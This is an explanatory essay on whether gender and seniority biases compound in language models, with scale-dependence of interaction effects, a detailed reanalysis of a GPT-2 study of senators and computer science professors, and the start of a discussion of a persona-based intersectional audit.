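# Gender, Seniority and Status in Language Models: Whether Biases Compound

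## What it means for two biases to compound

Language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text to predict which word comes next. They also learn patterns in how people write about women and men, so their output varies with gender. A model uses "she" for some occupations and "he" for others, and it may score the same résumé differently if the first name changes. Researchers say a model has a gender bias when changing only the gender changes the output.

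Besides having a gender, people are junior or senior, young or old, rich or poor. A model may treat people differently based on any of these attributes, but most studies examine one at a time, which leaves open how biases act together. A model may apply a gender bias and a seniority bias to a senior woman independently, or the two may combine to produce an effect that neither would lead us to expect. Writers on the subject use "compounding" for both situations, which have different causes and require different tests.

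### Two theories behind the question

The best-known statement of the general problem comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. Her 1989 paper, *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, examined how American courts handled discrimination claims by Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women challenged the company's seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a seniority-based layoff. The court would hear a claim of race discrimination or of sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It found no sex discrimination, because the company had hired women before 1964, all of them white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended merging it with another case against the company. Neither claim addressed what had happened to Black women in particular. Crenshaw's account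 of such discrimination includes both additive effects and effects beyond addition, although her most quoted line, that Black women's experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", suggests only the latter. Nine pages later, she writes that Black women sometimes meet discrimination much as white women do, sometimes as Black men do, often as the combined effect of both kinds, and sometimes as something that is not a sum at all.

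For gender and rank, the sharper prediction comes from social psychology. Eagly and Karau (2002), in *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders*, start from a clash of expectations. As *Servant Leadership Through a Gendered Lens* later restates it, people expect women to be communal (warm, considerate) and leaders to be agentic (assertive, dominant). People therefore see women as less suitable candidates for leading roles, and think less of leader-like behaviour when a woman shows it. Eagly and Karau found both prejudices especially where the clash is strong, so the penalty for being a woman should be larger in leading roles than in subordinate ones. A meta-analysis by Koenig and colleagues (2011), *Are leader stereotypes masculine?*, fits this prediction. It found that people picture leaders as more masculine in high-status roles than in moderate-status ones, and as less masculine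 in education than in other fields. However, *Agentic women and communal leadership* (2010) describes conditions under which women at the very top gain an advantage, one of which is that observers credit the success to the leader herself. Seniority is also an imperfect stand-in for leadership, since a state's "senior" US senator, for example, is just the one who has served longer.

### How researchers read a bias off a model

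Developers build a modern assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word in a large body of text, and after each prediction a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual word slightly more probable. The result, called a pretrained or base model, continues text. If given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training material. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and then reinforcing the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. They can also use this stage to discourage prejudiced answers, so a bias in a base model may not remain in the assistant, and a finding about an assistant may not apply to its base model.

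The most direct way to look for a bias is to measure the probability a model assigns to a text. A researcher takes a sentence about a junior senator, changes only "junior" to "senior" in a copy, and compares the two sentences, which are called a counterfactual pair. The usual measure is perplexity, the geometric mean of the inverse probability the model gives each word in the text. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among 50 equally likely words. Honnavalli, Parekh and colleagues (2022) applied this method to GPT-2, a base model from OpenAI, in *Towards Understanding Gender-Seniority Compound Bias in Natural Language Generation*. They also had GPT-2 continue openings such as "The senior senator is", and human annotators recorded whether the language in the continuations was male or female.

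With assistants, researchers more often ask for a score or a decision, such as a résumé rating, a salary or a choice between candidates. They keep the task the same and change only the person's identity. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM GerryMandering* that such an audit measures how a model treats a person, not which words it associates with them. A model may assign a high probability to "he" after "the senior senator" and still give a man and a woman with identical résumés the same score, so evidence about word associations is weak evidence about treatment, and vice versa.

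### The two-by-two table

The smallest design that can show compounding has four groups: junior women, junior men, senior women and senior men. Suppose a model rates people in each group and a researcher records how often it gives the top rating. The interaction is then a difference of differences:

(senior woman − junior woman) − (senior man − junior man)

The first bracket is the change that seniority brings for women, and the second is the change it brings for men. Rearranging the four terms gives (senior woman − senior man) − (junior woman − junior man), which is the gender gap at the senior rank minus the gender gap at the junior rank. The value is the same, so a study that reports both "women gain less from seniority than men" and "the gender gap is wider at the top" has reported one finding in two wordings.

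If the interaction is zero, senior women's rate equals the additive prediction, which combines the separate effects of gender and seniority: junior women's rate plus senior men's rate, minus junior men's rate. In the invented figures below, the model gives a top rating to 40% of junior women, 60% of junior men and 40% of senior men, so the additive prediction for senior women is 20%. Only the actual rate for senior women changes from row to row.

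| Pattern | Senior women's rate | Gap between women and men, junior | Gap, senior | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20% | −20 points | −20 points | 0 |
| Compounding | 10% | −20 points | −30 points | −10 points |
| Offsetting | 35% | −20 points | −5 points | +15 points |
| Reversal | 50% | −20 points | +10 points | +30 points |

Two biases can offset each other, though this is easy to forget in a literature about disadvantage. Health researchers take it for granted. *Intersectional inequalities in COVID-19 hospitalisation and mortality*, for example, notes that some combinations of identity make people more vulnerable while others protect them.

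In the row for addition, which causes most of the confusion, senior women have the lowest rate of the four groups, half that of either junior women or senior men. Many audits would report an intersectional bias here because they apply what Rahul and colleagues call the single-attribute criterion, which flags any combination that fares worse than each of its attributes alone. Two effects that merely add will usually meet this criterion. In simulated data without any interaction, it still flagged about 66 of 738 combinations. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, raised a related doubt about the fairness metrics commonly used for classifiers. In Rahul and colleagues' summary, these metrics respond more to additive bias than to interaction. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the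 lens of counterfactuals* (2025) observes that most AI research on intersectionality follows an additive model, measuring gaps between subgroups and trying to shrink them.

Two biases can produce a large combined gap without interacting, because effects that simply add also pull the best-placed and worst-placed combinations further apart than either effect would alone. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, an audit of the explanations that models write for science students, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) conclude that biases interact to produce gaps larger than their independent effects predict. They cite a gap of 1.15 school grades in the difficulty of the explanations across combinations of college tier and family income. They may be right about the interaction, but testing for it requires subtracting the sum of the two separate effects from that gap.

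### Dependence on the scale

The result of the subtraction depends on how the gap is measured. In the row for addition, the gap is 20 percentage points at both ranks, so there is no interaction when the gap is measured in percentage points. Other standard measures of the same four rates give different answers.

| Measure, women compared with men | Junior (40% and 60%) | Senior (20% and 40%) | Gap at the senior rank |
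|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | −20 points | −20 points | the same |
| Ratio of rates | 0.67 | 0.50 | wider |
| Odds ratio | 0.44 | 0.375 | wider |
| Ratio of rates of missing the top rating | 1.50 | 1.33 | narrower |

Odds are the chance of getting the rating divided by the chance of not getting it. They are 0.4/0.6 for junior women and 0.6/0.4 for junior men, and the first divided by the second is 0.44. The last line of the table counts failures instead of successes. At the junior rank, 60% of women and 40% of men miss the top rating, compared with 80% of women and 60% of men at the senior rank. So correct calculations from the same ratings can support the claim that the biases add, that they compound or that they offset one another.

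Epidemiologists have known for decades that whether two effects compound can depend on the scale used to measure them. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) illustrates this with lung cancer risk, which was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. On the difference scale, the two exposures together raise the risk by about 3 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. On the ratio scale, their joint effect is smaller than expected, because the risk with both is 41 times the baseline, while multiplying the separate ratios for smoking (8.6) and asbestos (6.1) gives about 52.

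If gender and seniority each affect a rate, they must interact on the difference scale, the ratio scale, or both. Let p00 be the rate in the reference group, p10 and p01 the rates with one attribute changed, and p11 the rate with both changed. No interaction on the difference scale means p11 = p10 + p01 − p00, and no interaction on the ratio scale means p11 × p00 = p10 × p01. Substituting the first equation into the second gives (p10 − p00) × (p01 − p00) = 0, which holds only if at least one attribute has no effect of its own. VanderWeele and Knol therefore conclude that reporting an interaction on some scale amounts to no more than reporting that both factors have an effect.

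Which scale to prefer depends on the purpose. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both, and they value differences because a difference gives the number of people affected. If a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 10% in another, the ratio is the same in both, but treating a hundred people cures three more in the first group and six more in the second. Measured as a difference, the bias of the model in the example is 20 fewer top ratings per hundred for women than for men at either rank. But the ratio matters more if an employer draws a shortlist from the top-rated candidates. With equal numbers of women and men in the pool, women make up 40% of the junior shortlist and 33% of the senior one.

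Analysts often test for interaction on whichever scale their software uses by default. For logistic regression, the standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, that is the odds-ratio scale, and using another scale takes extra work. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies in which 61% assessed some interaction but only one study reported an additive measure. Additive measures are probably rare in model audits too.

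Whether biases appear to compound in perplexity depends on the scale. If changing a name raises perplexity from 50 to 60 in junior sentences and from 100 to 120 in senior ones, the increase is twice as large in points for the senior sentences, but it is 20% in both cases, and the average log-probability per word changes by the same amount. Whole-number ratings can also create an apparent interaction when the underlying effects simply add. Rahul and colleagues give the example of an underlying score of 2.2 to which each of two attributes adds 0.2. Either attribute alone raises the score to 2.4, which still rounds to 2, but both together raise it to 2.6, which rounds to 3.

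Some patterns hold on any scale that keeps scores in order. One is a reversal, where women trail men at one rank and lead at the other. Another is a gap that is zero at one rank and nonzero at the other. Other patterns can appear or disappear with the choice of scale, as the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus argued in 1978 and as *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* repeats for memory tests that score the share of items recalled. The choice matters less when effects are small, because the scales then nearly agree. Partly for that reason, *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) defined additivity on probabilities when comparing simulated personas with an additive prediction. The models missed the human pattern under either rule.

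### Three baselines, and what an association is

Calling any such number a bias requires a standard, and the studies use three. The simplest is equal treatment, which means identical résumés should get identical scores regardless of the name. Another is the real-world share. In 2020 women held 26 of the 100 seats in the US Senate, and by Honnavalli and colleagues' figures they were 30% of junior senators and 22% of senior ones. To match the real-world share, a model would write about a woman in 26% of its sentences on senators, while equal treatment would require 50%. A model that reproduced the 30% and the 22% would link women with junior rank only as strongly as the Senate does, but even that may be undesirable in a product that screens applicants.

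The additive prediction is a different kind of standard because it comes from the model's own outputs and involves no view of what is fair or accurate. A model can match it exactly while scoring women 20 points lower than men at every rank. Rahul and colleagues therefore insist that their test does not measure harm, and they say that equating intersectionality with interaction is a working definition, distinct from the theory's own. *Understanding unequal ageing* makes a similar point about health research, where differences between groups such as older working-class Black women and younger middle-class white men are typically large and mostly additive. The lack of an interaction does not refute intersectionality there, and it would not show that a language model is unbiased either.

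An association between two axes differs from an interaction. If a model describes women as younger than men, it associates gender with age, and two numbers are enough to state this: the average age it gives women and the average it gives men. An interaction needs a third quantity, such as a rating or a salary, measured in all four combinations of gender and age. An association can still do harm indirectly. Suppose the model makes women five years younger on average and takes one point off a candidate's score for each missing year. Women then lose five points on average because they are described as younger, but the interaction is zero because each missing year lowers a woman's score by as much as a man's. The terms are easy to confuse because statisticians who model the counts in a two-by-two table call the association itself an interaction term. Honnavalli and colleagues' term "compound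 bias" has the same ambiguity. In their test of generated text, the outcome is the gender of the person described, recorded once for junior posts and once for senior ones, so the test measures an association between gender and rank.

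## Gender and seniority in GPT-2: US senators and professors

Honnavalli and colleagues used perplexity and generated sentences to test whether GPT-2 links women with junior posts and men with senior ones in two American professions, the Senate and university computer science. They conclude that the link exists in both professions and is stronger in GPT-2 than in reality. The perplexity results are inconsistent, but the generated sentences support the existence of the link reasonably well. The evidence that it is stronger than in reality is weak for senators and depends on the choice of baseline for professors.

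GPT-2 is small and old by the standards of 2026. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, according to *Better language models*. Because GPT-2 is a base model, its output follows the patterns of web text fairly directly.

### The texts

The senators are the 100 members of the 2020 Senate, one junior and one senior from each state. The professors are 2,220 computer scientists from a 2014 list of the top 50 US graduate programmes. American professors normally rise from assistant to associate to full professor. Honnavalli and colleagues treated assistant as the junior rank and associate as the senior one. They left out full professors because people usually shorten "full professor" to "professor", and a search for that word would also find every assistant and associate professor.

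To collect text, they searched Google for each person's full name and rank, both in quotation marks, as in "senior senator" and "Elizabeth Warren". They kept the snippets, the short extracts that Google shows under each result, from two pages of results for each senator and one page for each professor. They took the gender and rank labels from the existing lists of people, a method known as distant supervision. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then confirmed that each snippet contained the right name and rank.

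| Validated snippets | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Junior senators | 225 | 562 |
| Senior senators | 179 | 598 |
| Assistant professors | 1,064 | 1,018 |
| Associate professors | 1,064 | 1,033 |

The perplexity experiment used 179 snippets per group of senators and 1,018 per group of professors, because every group was cut to the size of the smallest one in its profession. Women held 11 of the 50 senior Senate seats, so the 179 snippets about senior women describe at most 11 people, with an average of at least 16 snippets each. One famous senator can therefore shift the group's average, and the snippets carry less information than snippets about 179 different women would.

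Each snippet then got two altered copies, one with a different rank and one with a different gender. The gender copy swaps the name for that of a randomly chosen person of the other gender and the same rank, and changes the pronouns to match. For example, one snippet begins "Our junior Senator Shelley Moore Capito sits on this important committee". The rank copy changes "junior" to "senior", and the gender copy replaces Capito with Tom Cotton, who is also a junior senator.

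### Perplexity as a measure of bias

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of m tokens, the perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/m) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to token number i after reading all the tokens before it. Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/50. The probability of the whole text is their product, 1/1,000, and the perplexity is the cube root of 1,000, which is 10. Honnavalli and colleagues describe perplexity simply as the inverse probability of the text, but the standard definition, as in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, averages over the tokens. Otherwise long texts would always score higher than short ones.

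Because of the averaging, changing one word also moves a snippet's perplexity only a little. If a swap makes one token in a 30-token snippet half as probable, the perplexity rises by a factor of the thirtieth root of 2, or about 2.3%, which would take it from 60 to 61.4. A change of one point can therefore correspond to a fairly large change in the probability of a word.

A difference in perplexity need not come from a stereotype. Some names appeared far more often than others in GPT-2's training data, and a rare name raises the perplexity of almost any sentence, whatever job it describes. To measure how much this matters, Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, took 44 stereotypes that people had reported in earlier research, each about one of four ethnic groups, and checked whether the names with the lowest perplexity belonged to the group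 in the stereotype. With GPT-2 they did in 31.8% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Adjusting for each group's average perplexity across all descriptions raised the figure to 50%. The adjustment improved accuracy for five of the seven models tested, including Llama 3, a much newer model from Meta.

Honnavalli and colleagues made no such adjustment, but their design allows a partial remedy. If women's names raise perplexity by the same amount at both ranks, the increase cancels out of the interaction between gender and seniority.

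Honnavalli and colleagues also report the average perplexity of each group, which a few very odd snippets can dominate. *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022), which also used perplexities from GPT-2, compared whole distributions instead. For each pair of descriptors, such as two words for age, it tests whether sentences with one word tend to have higher perplexity than sentences with the other. The bias score is the share of pairs for which the test finds a difference. Honnavalli and colleagues' significance tests also compare ranks rather than averages, so a large difference between their averages need not come with a small p-value, or vice versa.

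### Changing the rank

The table gives the average perplexity before and after a change of rank, measured with GPT-2 Large, the second largest of the model's four versions. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect.

| Group | Original | Rank changed | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior senators, women | 60.99 | 61.38 | +0.39 | 0.153 |
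| Junior senators, men | 63.79 | 63.09 | −0.70 | 0.034 |
| Senior senators, women | 48.04 | 48.79 | +0.75 | <0.01 |
| Senior senators, men | 54.72 | 56.41 | +1.69 | <0.01 |
| Assistant professors, women | 79.25 | 78.08 | −1.17 | 0.268 |
| Assistant professors, men | 73.52 | 72.76 | −0.76 | 0.379 |
| Associate professors, women | 78.05 | 80.03 | +1.98 | <0.01 |
| Associate professors, men | 78.87 | 80.48 | +1.61 | 0.003 |

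For senators, the changes fit compounding. Promoting a junior senator to "senior" raises perplexity by 0.39 points for women, making the text slightly less probable, and lowers it by 0.70 points for men, making the text more probable. The interaction is the difference between these changes, 1.09 points against women. Demoting a senior senator raises perplexity by 1.69 points for men and 0.75 for women, so the senior rank again fits men better, by 0.94 points. In a snippet of 30 tokens, gaps of this size would mean that changing "junior" to "senior" raises the probability of texts about men relative to texts about women by a factor of roughly 1.6 or 1.7. This effect is modest, but it would matter if it were reliable.

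For professors, the same calculation gives the opposite sign. Promotion from assistant to associate lowers perplexity by 1.17 points for women and 0.76 for men, and demotion raises it by 1.98 for women and 1.61 for men. In both cases, the change favors "associate" by about 0.4 points more for women than for men. These signs stay the same when the changes are measured in percent. Honnavalli and colleagues describe a strong association between seniority and gender, but for professors they note only that "associate" is the more probable rank for both genders, without comparing the size of the change for women and men.

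They also report no test of the interaction in either profession. Each p-value in the table comes from comparing one group's original texts with their altered copies. The change for junior men passes the usual threshold of 0.05 and the change for junior women does not, but this is not evidence that the two changes differ, because two nearly equal effects can easily fall on opposite sides of a threshold. A proper test would calculate the change for every snippet, compare the women's changes with the men's, and account for many snippets describing the same person. The dataset is public, so someone could still run this test.

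Using real senators also makes the results harder to interpret. Elizabeth Warren is the senior senator from Massachusetts, and that phrase probably appears many times in the millions of web pages used to train the model. Calling her the junior senator would raise the perplexity because it contradicts the training text, even without any stereotype. If journalists mention the rank of senior men more often than that of senior women, perhaps because the men have served longer, then calling the men junior would raise the perplexity more for the same reason. Invented names would have avoided this problem but made the text less natural.

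### Changing the name

Fame causes more trouble when the name itself changes. The next table gives the perplexities after a swap to the other gender.

| Group | Original | Name changed | Change | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior senators, women | 60.99 | 71.66 | +10.67 | +17.5% |
| Junior senators, men | 63.79 | 72.54 | +8.75 | +13.7% |
| Senior senators, women | 48.04 | 62.29 | +14.25 | +29.7% |
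| Senior senators, men | 54.72 | 62.48 | +7.76 | +14.2% |
| Assistant professors, women | 79.25 | 79.65 | +0.40 | +0.5% |
| Assistant professors, men | 73.52 | 80.09 | +6.57 | +8.9% |
| Associate professors, women | 78.05 | 79.52 | +1.47 | +1.9% |
| Associate professors, men | 78.87 | 85.75 | +6.88 | +8.7% |

Every swap among senators raises the perplexity by a lot, whether a man replaces a woman or a woman replaces a man. A bias against women should raise it in one direction and lower it in the other. More likely, the swap separates a well-known person from the facts in the rest of the snippet. Capito represents West Virginia and Cotton represents Arkansas, so a text that goes on to mention West Virginia becomes improbable with Cotton's name in it.

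An earlier paper, *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020), shows how closely GPT-2 ties names to politicians. Shwartz and colleagues gave the largest version of GPT-2 a first name and recorded the probability of the next word. After "Bernie" alone, "Sanders" had a probability of 67%. After "Elizabeth" alone, no surname stood out, but when the opening words mentioned a new report from CNN, the probability of "Warren" rose to 90%. They also tested GPT-2 Large, the version in Honnavalli and colleagues' perplexity experiment, on the first names of people in the news. It gave the right surname for 66% of them after the CNN opening and for 17% after an opening that introduced a best friend. An older model trained on fiction gave the right surname for 7% after the CNN opening.

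A surname that GPT-2 can predict from the first name adds almost nothing to the perplexity of the text, while an obscure surname adds a great deal. Honnavalli and colleagues acknowledge that the results for senators vary with how recognisable the person is. Professors are the better group for this comparison because most of them are little known.

Among professors, replacing a woman's name with a man's makes no detectable difference to perplexity, but replacing a man's name with a woman's raises it by 6.57 points for assistant professors and 6.88 for associate professors. Honnavalli and colleagues interpret this as a bias against women that is greater at the higher rank. The asymmetry is real, although it could partly reflect how common the names are. But the claim about rank rests on a difference of 0.31 points, and the order reverses in percentage terms because associate professors start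 from a higher perplexity. The increase is 8.9% for assistant professors and 8.7% for associate professors.

The swaps in the other direction also help test the claim. Suppose that any swap raises perplexity by some amount, because the new name fits the text less well than the original, and that a woman's name adds a further penalty. Replacing a man with a woman then raises perplexity by the swap effect plus the penalty, and replacing a woman with a man raises it by the swap effect minus the penalty, so the penalty is half the difference between the two. It is (6.57 − 0.40)/2, or about 3.1 points, for assistant professors and (6.88 − 1.47)/2, or about 2.7, for associate professors, which makes it slightly smaller at the higher rank. For senators it is negative, about −1.0 at the junior rank and −3.2 at the senior rank, which means that women's names fit better than men's, especially among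 senior senators. A few very famous women could produce the senior figure, so it would be rash to conclude that GPT-2 favours senior women.

These estimates, recalculated from the published averages, can be compared with those from the change of rank. A positive number means that the senior rank fits women worse than men, which must be true if the biases compound.

| Source of the estimate | Senators | Professors |
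|---|---|---|
| Rank changed in junior texts | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Rank changed in senior texts | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| Names changed, both directions combined | −2.3 | −0.4 |

All three rows estimate the same interaction, but for senators the estimates differ even in sign because of the study's design. Honnavalli and colleagues changed the name in one copy of a snippet and the rank in another, but made no copy with both changed. As a result, no single snippet supplies all four cells of the table, and every estimate has to compare texts about different people with different levels of fame. The missing copy would be easy to add. For professors, the estimates agree better, but they are small and tend to point against compounding.

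### Counting women and men in generated text

In the other experiment, which used no names, Honnavalli and colleagues wrote ten gender-neutral openings about a senator, such as "The senator is", and made versions with "junior senator" and "senior senator". GPT-2 continued each opening 50 times, producing 500 texts for each of the three sets. The temperature was 1, which means the model chose each word at random with exactly the probability it had assigned to that word. The researchers did the same for "professor", "assistant professor" and "associate professor".

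Mechanical Turk workers then marked whether the language about the subject was female, male, both or neither. One continuation of "The senior senator is" was "in Washington preparing for her", which counts as female. Honnavalli and colleagues compared the share of women in these texts with the share of women in the real profession.

| Prompt | Women in GPT-2's texts | Women in reality |
|---|---|---|
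| Senator | 16.5% | 26.0% |
| Junior senator | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| Senior senator | 15.1% | 22.0% |
| Professor | 15.8% | 22.6% |
| Assistant professor | 42.4% | 23.9% |
| Associate professor | 34.1% | 22.6% |

Under all three senator prompts, the share of women among the senators GPT-2 wrote about was lower than in the actual Senate. The gap was statistically significant only for the plain prompt, where it was 9.5 percentage points. The p-values were 0.14 for "junior senator" and 0.06 for "senior senator".

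Comparing the junior and senior prompts shows whether rank matters. Women's share is 8.4 points higher after "junior senator" than after "senior senator". In the Senate itself it was 8 points higher among junior members, so by this measure GPT-2 reproduced the real difference almost exactly. By odds ratio, GPT-2 seems to exaggerate the difference somewhat. The odds that a text is about a woman are 0.235/0.765 for the junior prompt and 0.151/0.849 for the senior one, a ratio of 1.73. The Senate's ratio is 1.52. GPT-2's ratio is higher mainly because its share of women is lower at both ranks, which makes a similar gap in points larger in relative terms.

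Among professors, GPT-2 exaggerates the gap between assistant and associate in both percentage points and odds ratios. The gap is 8.3 points in the generated text and 1.3 points in reality, and the odds ratios are 1.42 and 1.08, respectively.

Honnavalli and colleagues tested each share against its real counterpart but did not test whether the gap between ranks exceeds the real gap. We can roughly estimate the uncertainty from their percentages. The standard error of a log odds ratio is the square root of 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, where a, b, c and d are the numbers of texts about women and men at each rank. If all 500 texts in each set are included, the counts for senators would be about 117.5, 382.5, 75.5 and 424.5, and the standard error about 0.16.

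The true counts must be lower than 500 because the percentages for women and men add up to 100, which means they leave out texts with no gendered language or with both kinds. The study does not report how many texts remained. With 500 texts, a shortfall of 6.5 points for junior senators would give a p-value of about 0.02 or less, but the reported value is 0.14. The reported p-values are consistent with between 100 and 230 gendered texts per set, depending on how the test treated the real shares. The table therefore shows the 95% intervals for 500 texts and for 200.

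| Odds ratio, junior to senior | GPT-2 | Reality | Interval with 500 texts | Interval with 200 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senators | 1.73 | 1.52 | 1.25 to 2.38 | 1.04 to 2.87 |
| Professors | 1.42 | 1.08 | 1.10 to 1.84 | 0.95 to 2.13 |

An odds ratio of 1 means that rank makes no difference to the gender in the text. Even with 200 texts per set, pooling the two professions gives an odds ratio of about 1.5, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.1, so GPT-2 probably writes about women more often when the post is junior. The evidence that it exaggerates the real difference is much weaker. For senators, the real value of 1.52 lies well inside the interval whichever count is right. For professors, the real value falls just outside the interval with 500 texts and inside it with 200, and the excess stays significant only if about 420 of every 500 texts were gendered. These intervals are also somewhat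 too narrow, because they treat 50 continuations of the same opening as unrelated.

Honnavalli and colleagues also argue that seniority amplifies the gender bias, because GPT-2 wrote about women less often after "senior senator" than after plain "senator". That difference is 1.4 points, and its standard error would be about 2.3 points with 500 texts per prompt, so it could easily be chance. Most of the effect comes from the word "junior", which raised women's share by 7 points.

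### The trouble with "professor"

The plain prompt "senator" gave 16.5% women, which lies between the figures for junior and senior senators, as it would if the word covered both. For professors, the plain prompt gave 15.8%, far below both "assistant professor" and "associate professor". This figure cannot be an average over the ranks. If GPT-2 mixed assistant, associate and full professors in their real proportions in computer science, and wrote about no women among the full professors, the other two ranks would still bring the total to about 20%.

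Without a rank, the word "professor" probably calls up a different set of people. On web pages it often refers only to full professors, which is why Honnavalli and colleagues left that rank out of their searches, but it also appears in fiction and as a loose name for any university teacher. Only the comparison between ranks is usable. Adding either "assistant" or "associate" raised women's share steeply, so a comparison with the plain prompt would suggest that a higher rank reduces the bias towards men among professors and slightly increases it among senators.

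The real-world figure for the plain prompt depends on who counts as a "professor". It comes from the 2019 Taulbee Survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada, which the Computing Research Association published in CRA's *May 2020 CRN* (2020). Women were 23.9% of assistant professors, 22.6% of associate professors and 15.7% of full professors. They were also 22.6% of all academic staff in the survey, including instructors, researchers and postdocs, and Honnavalli and colleagues seem to have matched this figure with "professor". Women were 19.7% of the three professorial ranks combined. If "professor" means full professor, the real share is 15.7%, almost the same as GPT-2's 15.8%.

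Stopping at associate professor also weakens the test of seniority, because it leaves out the step where the real difference is largest. In the survey, women's share fell by only 1.3 points between assistant and associate professor, and then by 6.9 points between associate and full professor. If the plain prompt does stand for full professors, the odds ratio between assistant and full professors would be 3.9 in the generated text, against 1.7 in the survey. That would be the study's best evidence that GPT-2 exaggerates the association between gender and rank, but it depends on a guess about what "professor" means in web text. An opening such as "The full professor is" would have tested that guess. The word "assistant" may also have an effect of its own, since it is a job title in many offices and may lead GPT-2 to write about women for reasons unrelated to academic rank.

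Honnavalli and colleagues describe the professor prompts as versions of the senator prompts that use academic ranks. If those prompts did not mention computer science, there is no reason to expect GPT-2 to match the share of women in that field. Across all fields, women were 50% of assistant professors, 45% of associate professors and 32.5% of full professors, according to CSWS's *AAUP report shows challenges faced by women in academia*, which summarizes figures from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). AAUP's *Data Snapshot* dates these figures to autumn 2018.

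Against this baseline, the finding that GPT-2 overestimates the number of women professors reverses. The share of women in the generated texts is too low by 8 percentage points for assistant professors and 11 for associate professors. The real odds ratio between the two ranks is 1.22 instead of 1.08, which falls within GPT-2's interval even if all 500 texts counted.

The baseline has also changed since then. CRA's *Faculty Demographics* reports that in 2025 women were 28.3% of assistant professors, 23.2% of associate professors and 20.3% of full professors in computing. The odds ratio between assistant and associate professors is now about 1.3, so anyone who repeats the test with a newer model but the old shares could mistake a change in the profession for a bias in the model.

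### Causes, consequences and later work

Honnavalli and colleagues could not say where the association comes from, because they had no access to GPT-2's training text. If the text is the source, they suggest also training the model on copies of it with the genders and ranks swapped. If the training procedure is the source, they point to earlier methods that constrain a model's predictions so that it does not amplify imbalances in its data. Adding swapped copies would push a model towards equal numbers of women and men at every rank, while limiting amplification would leave it close to the imbalance it learned from. GPT-2's gap between ranks for senators is about as large as the Senate's, so the senator results would need a remedy only if the goal were equal numbers.

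They warn that products built on GPT-2, such as résumé screeners and chatbots for personnel departments, may harm women at work. This worry is reasonable but goes beyond the experiments, which did not have GPT-2 score candidates or recommend anyone for promotion.

No replication on a later model appears to have been published, though a small one could have gone unnoticed. *With a Grain of SALT* (2024), on the fairness of language models across social groups, cites the study. The nearest later work is *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), which varies group and seniority but examines the recommendations that newer models give. A direct replication would take few resources with any base model that has publicly released parameters. The perplexity experiment cannot be run on assistants that do not give users word probabilities, but the sentence openings could still be used.

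## Combined effects separated from added effects: an audit with 10,000 Indian personas

Honnavalli and colleagues compared four groups in each profession. An audit of six attributes has hundreds of combinations, so auditors need a rule for finding those that differ from the sum of their parts. Rahul and colleagues use a small example to show why the usual rule, the single-attribute criterion, fails. Suppose a model rates described people for anxiety and depression. Calling the person a woman adds 3 points of anxiety, calling the person Muslim adds 4 points of depression, and neither label changes the effect of the other. On a chart with anxiety on one axis and depression on the other, women lie 3 points from the average person and Muslims lie 4. By Pythagoras's theorem, a Muslim woman lies 5 points away. Because 5 is more than 4, the criterion flags Muslim women as a case of intersectional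 bias, even though the two effects only add together.

### Why added effects meet the criterion

The criterion depends on what Rahul and colleagues call the excess, which is a combination's distance from the average persona minus the larger of its two parts' distances. Each label's effect can be drawn as an arrow starting at the average persona. If the labels don't interact, the combination lies at the end of the second arrow when that arrow starts from the tip of the first. This point is farther from the average persona than the tip of the longer arrow, making the excess positive, unless the two arrows point strongly against each other. The angle between them would have to exceed 120 degrees for arrows of equal length, or 112 degrees for arrows of 3 and 4 points, as in the example.

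The proof is short. Call the arrows u and v, with u at least as long as v. Then

|u + v|² − |u|² = |v|² + 2 u·v

and the excess is positive exactly when the dot product u·v is greater than −|v|²/2. The dot product is zero for arrows at a right angle and positive for arrows closer together than that, so all such pairs have a positive excess.

When a model answers dozens of questions about each person, the effects of two unrelated labels tend to be nearly at right angles to each other, well inside the limit. Rahul and colleagues checked this on 500 simulated datasets that contained no interaction. They found a positive excess for 89.5% of combinations when comparing individual answers and 75.5% when comparing nine trait scores.

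In an audit with a single outcome, such as a salary, an effect can only raise or lower that outcome. If gender and seniority do not interact, the criterion then tests only whether both move the salary in the same direction.

The criterion can also miss a real interaction. Suppose one label raises anxiety by 4 points and another lowers it by 4, so the two effects add to zero. If the model rates the combination 3 points above average, the interaction is 3 points, but the criterion doesn't flag it because the combination is closer to the average than either label alone. In this example, only an interaction of more than 4 points would be flagged.

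### Fairness metrics with the same weakness

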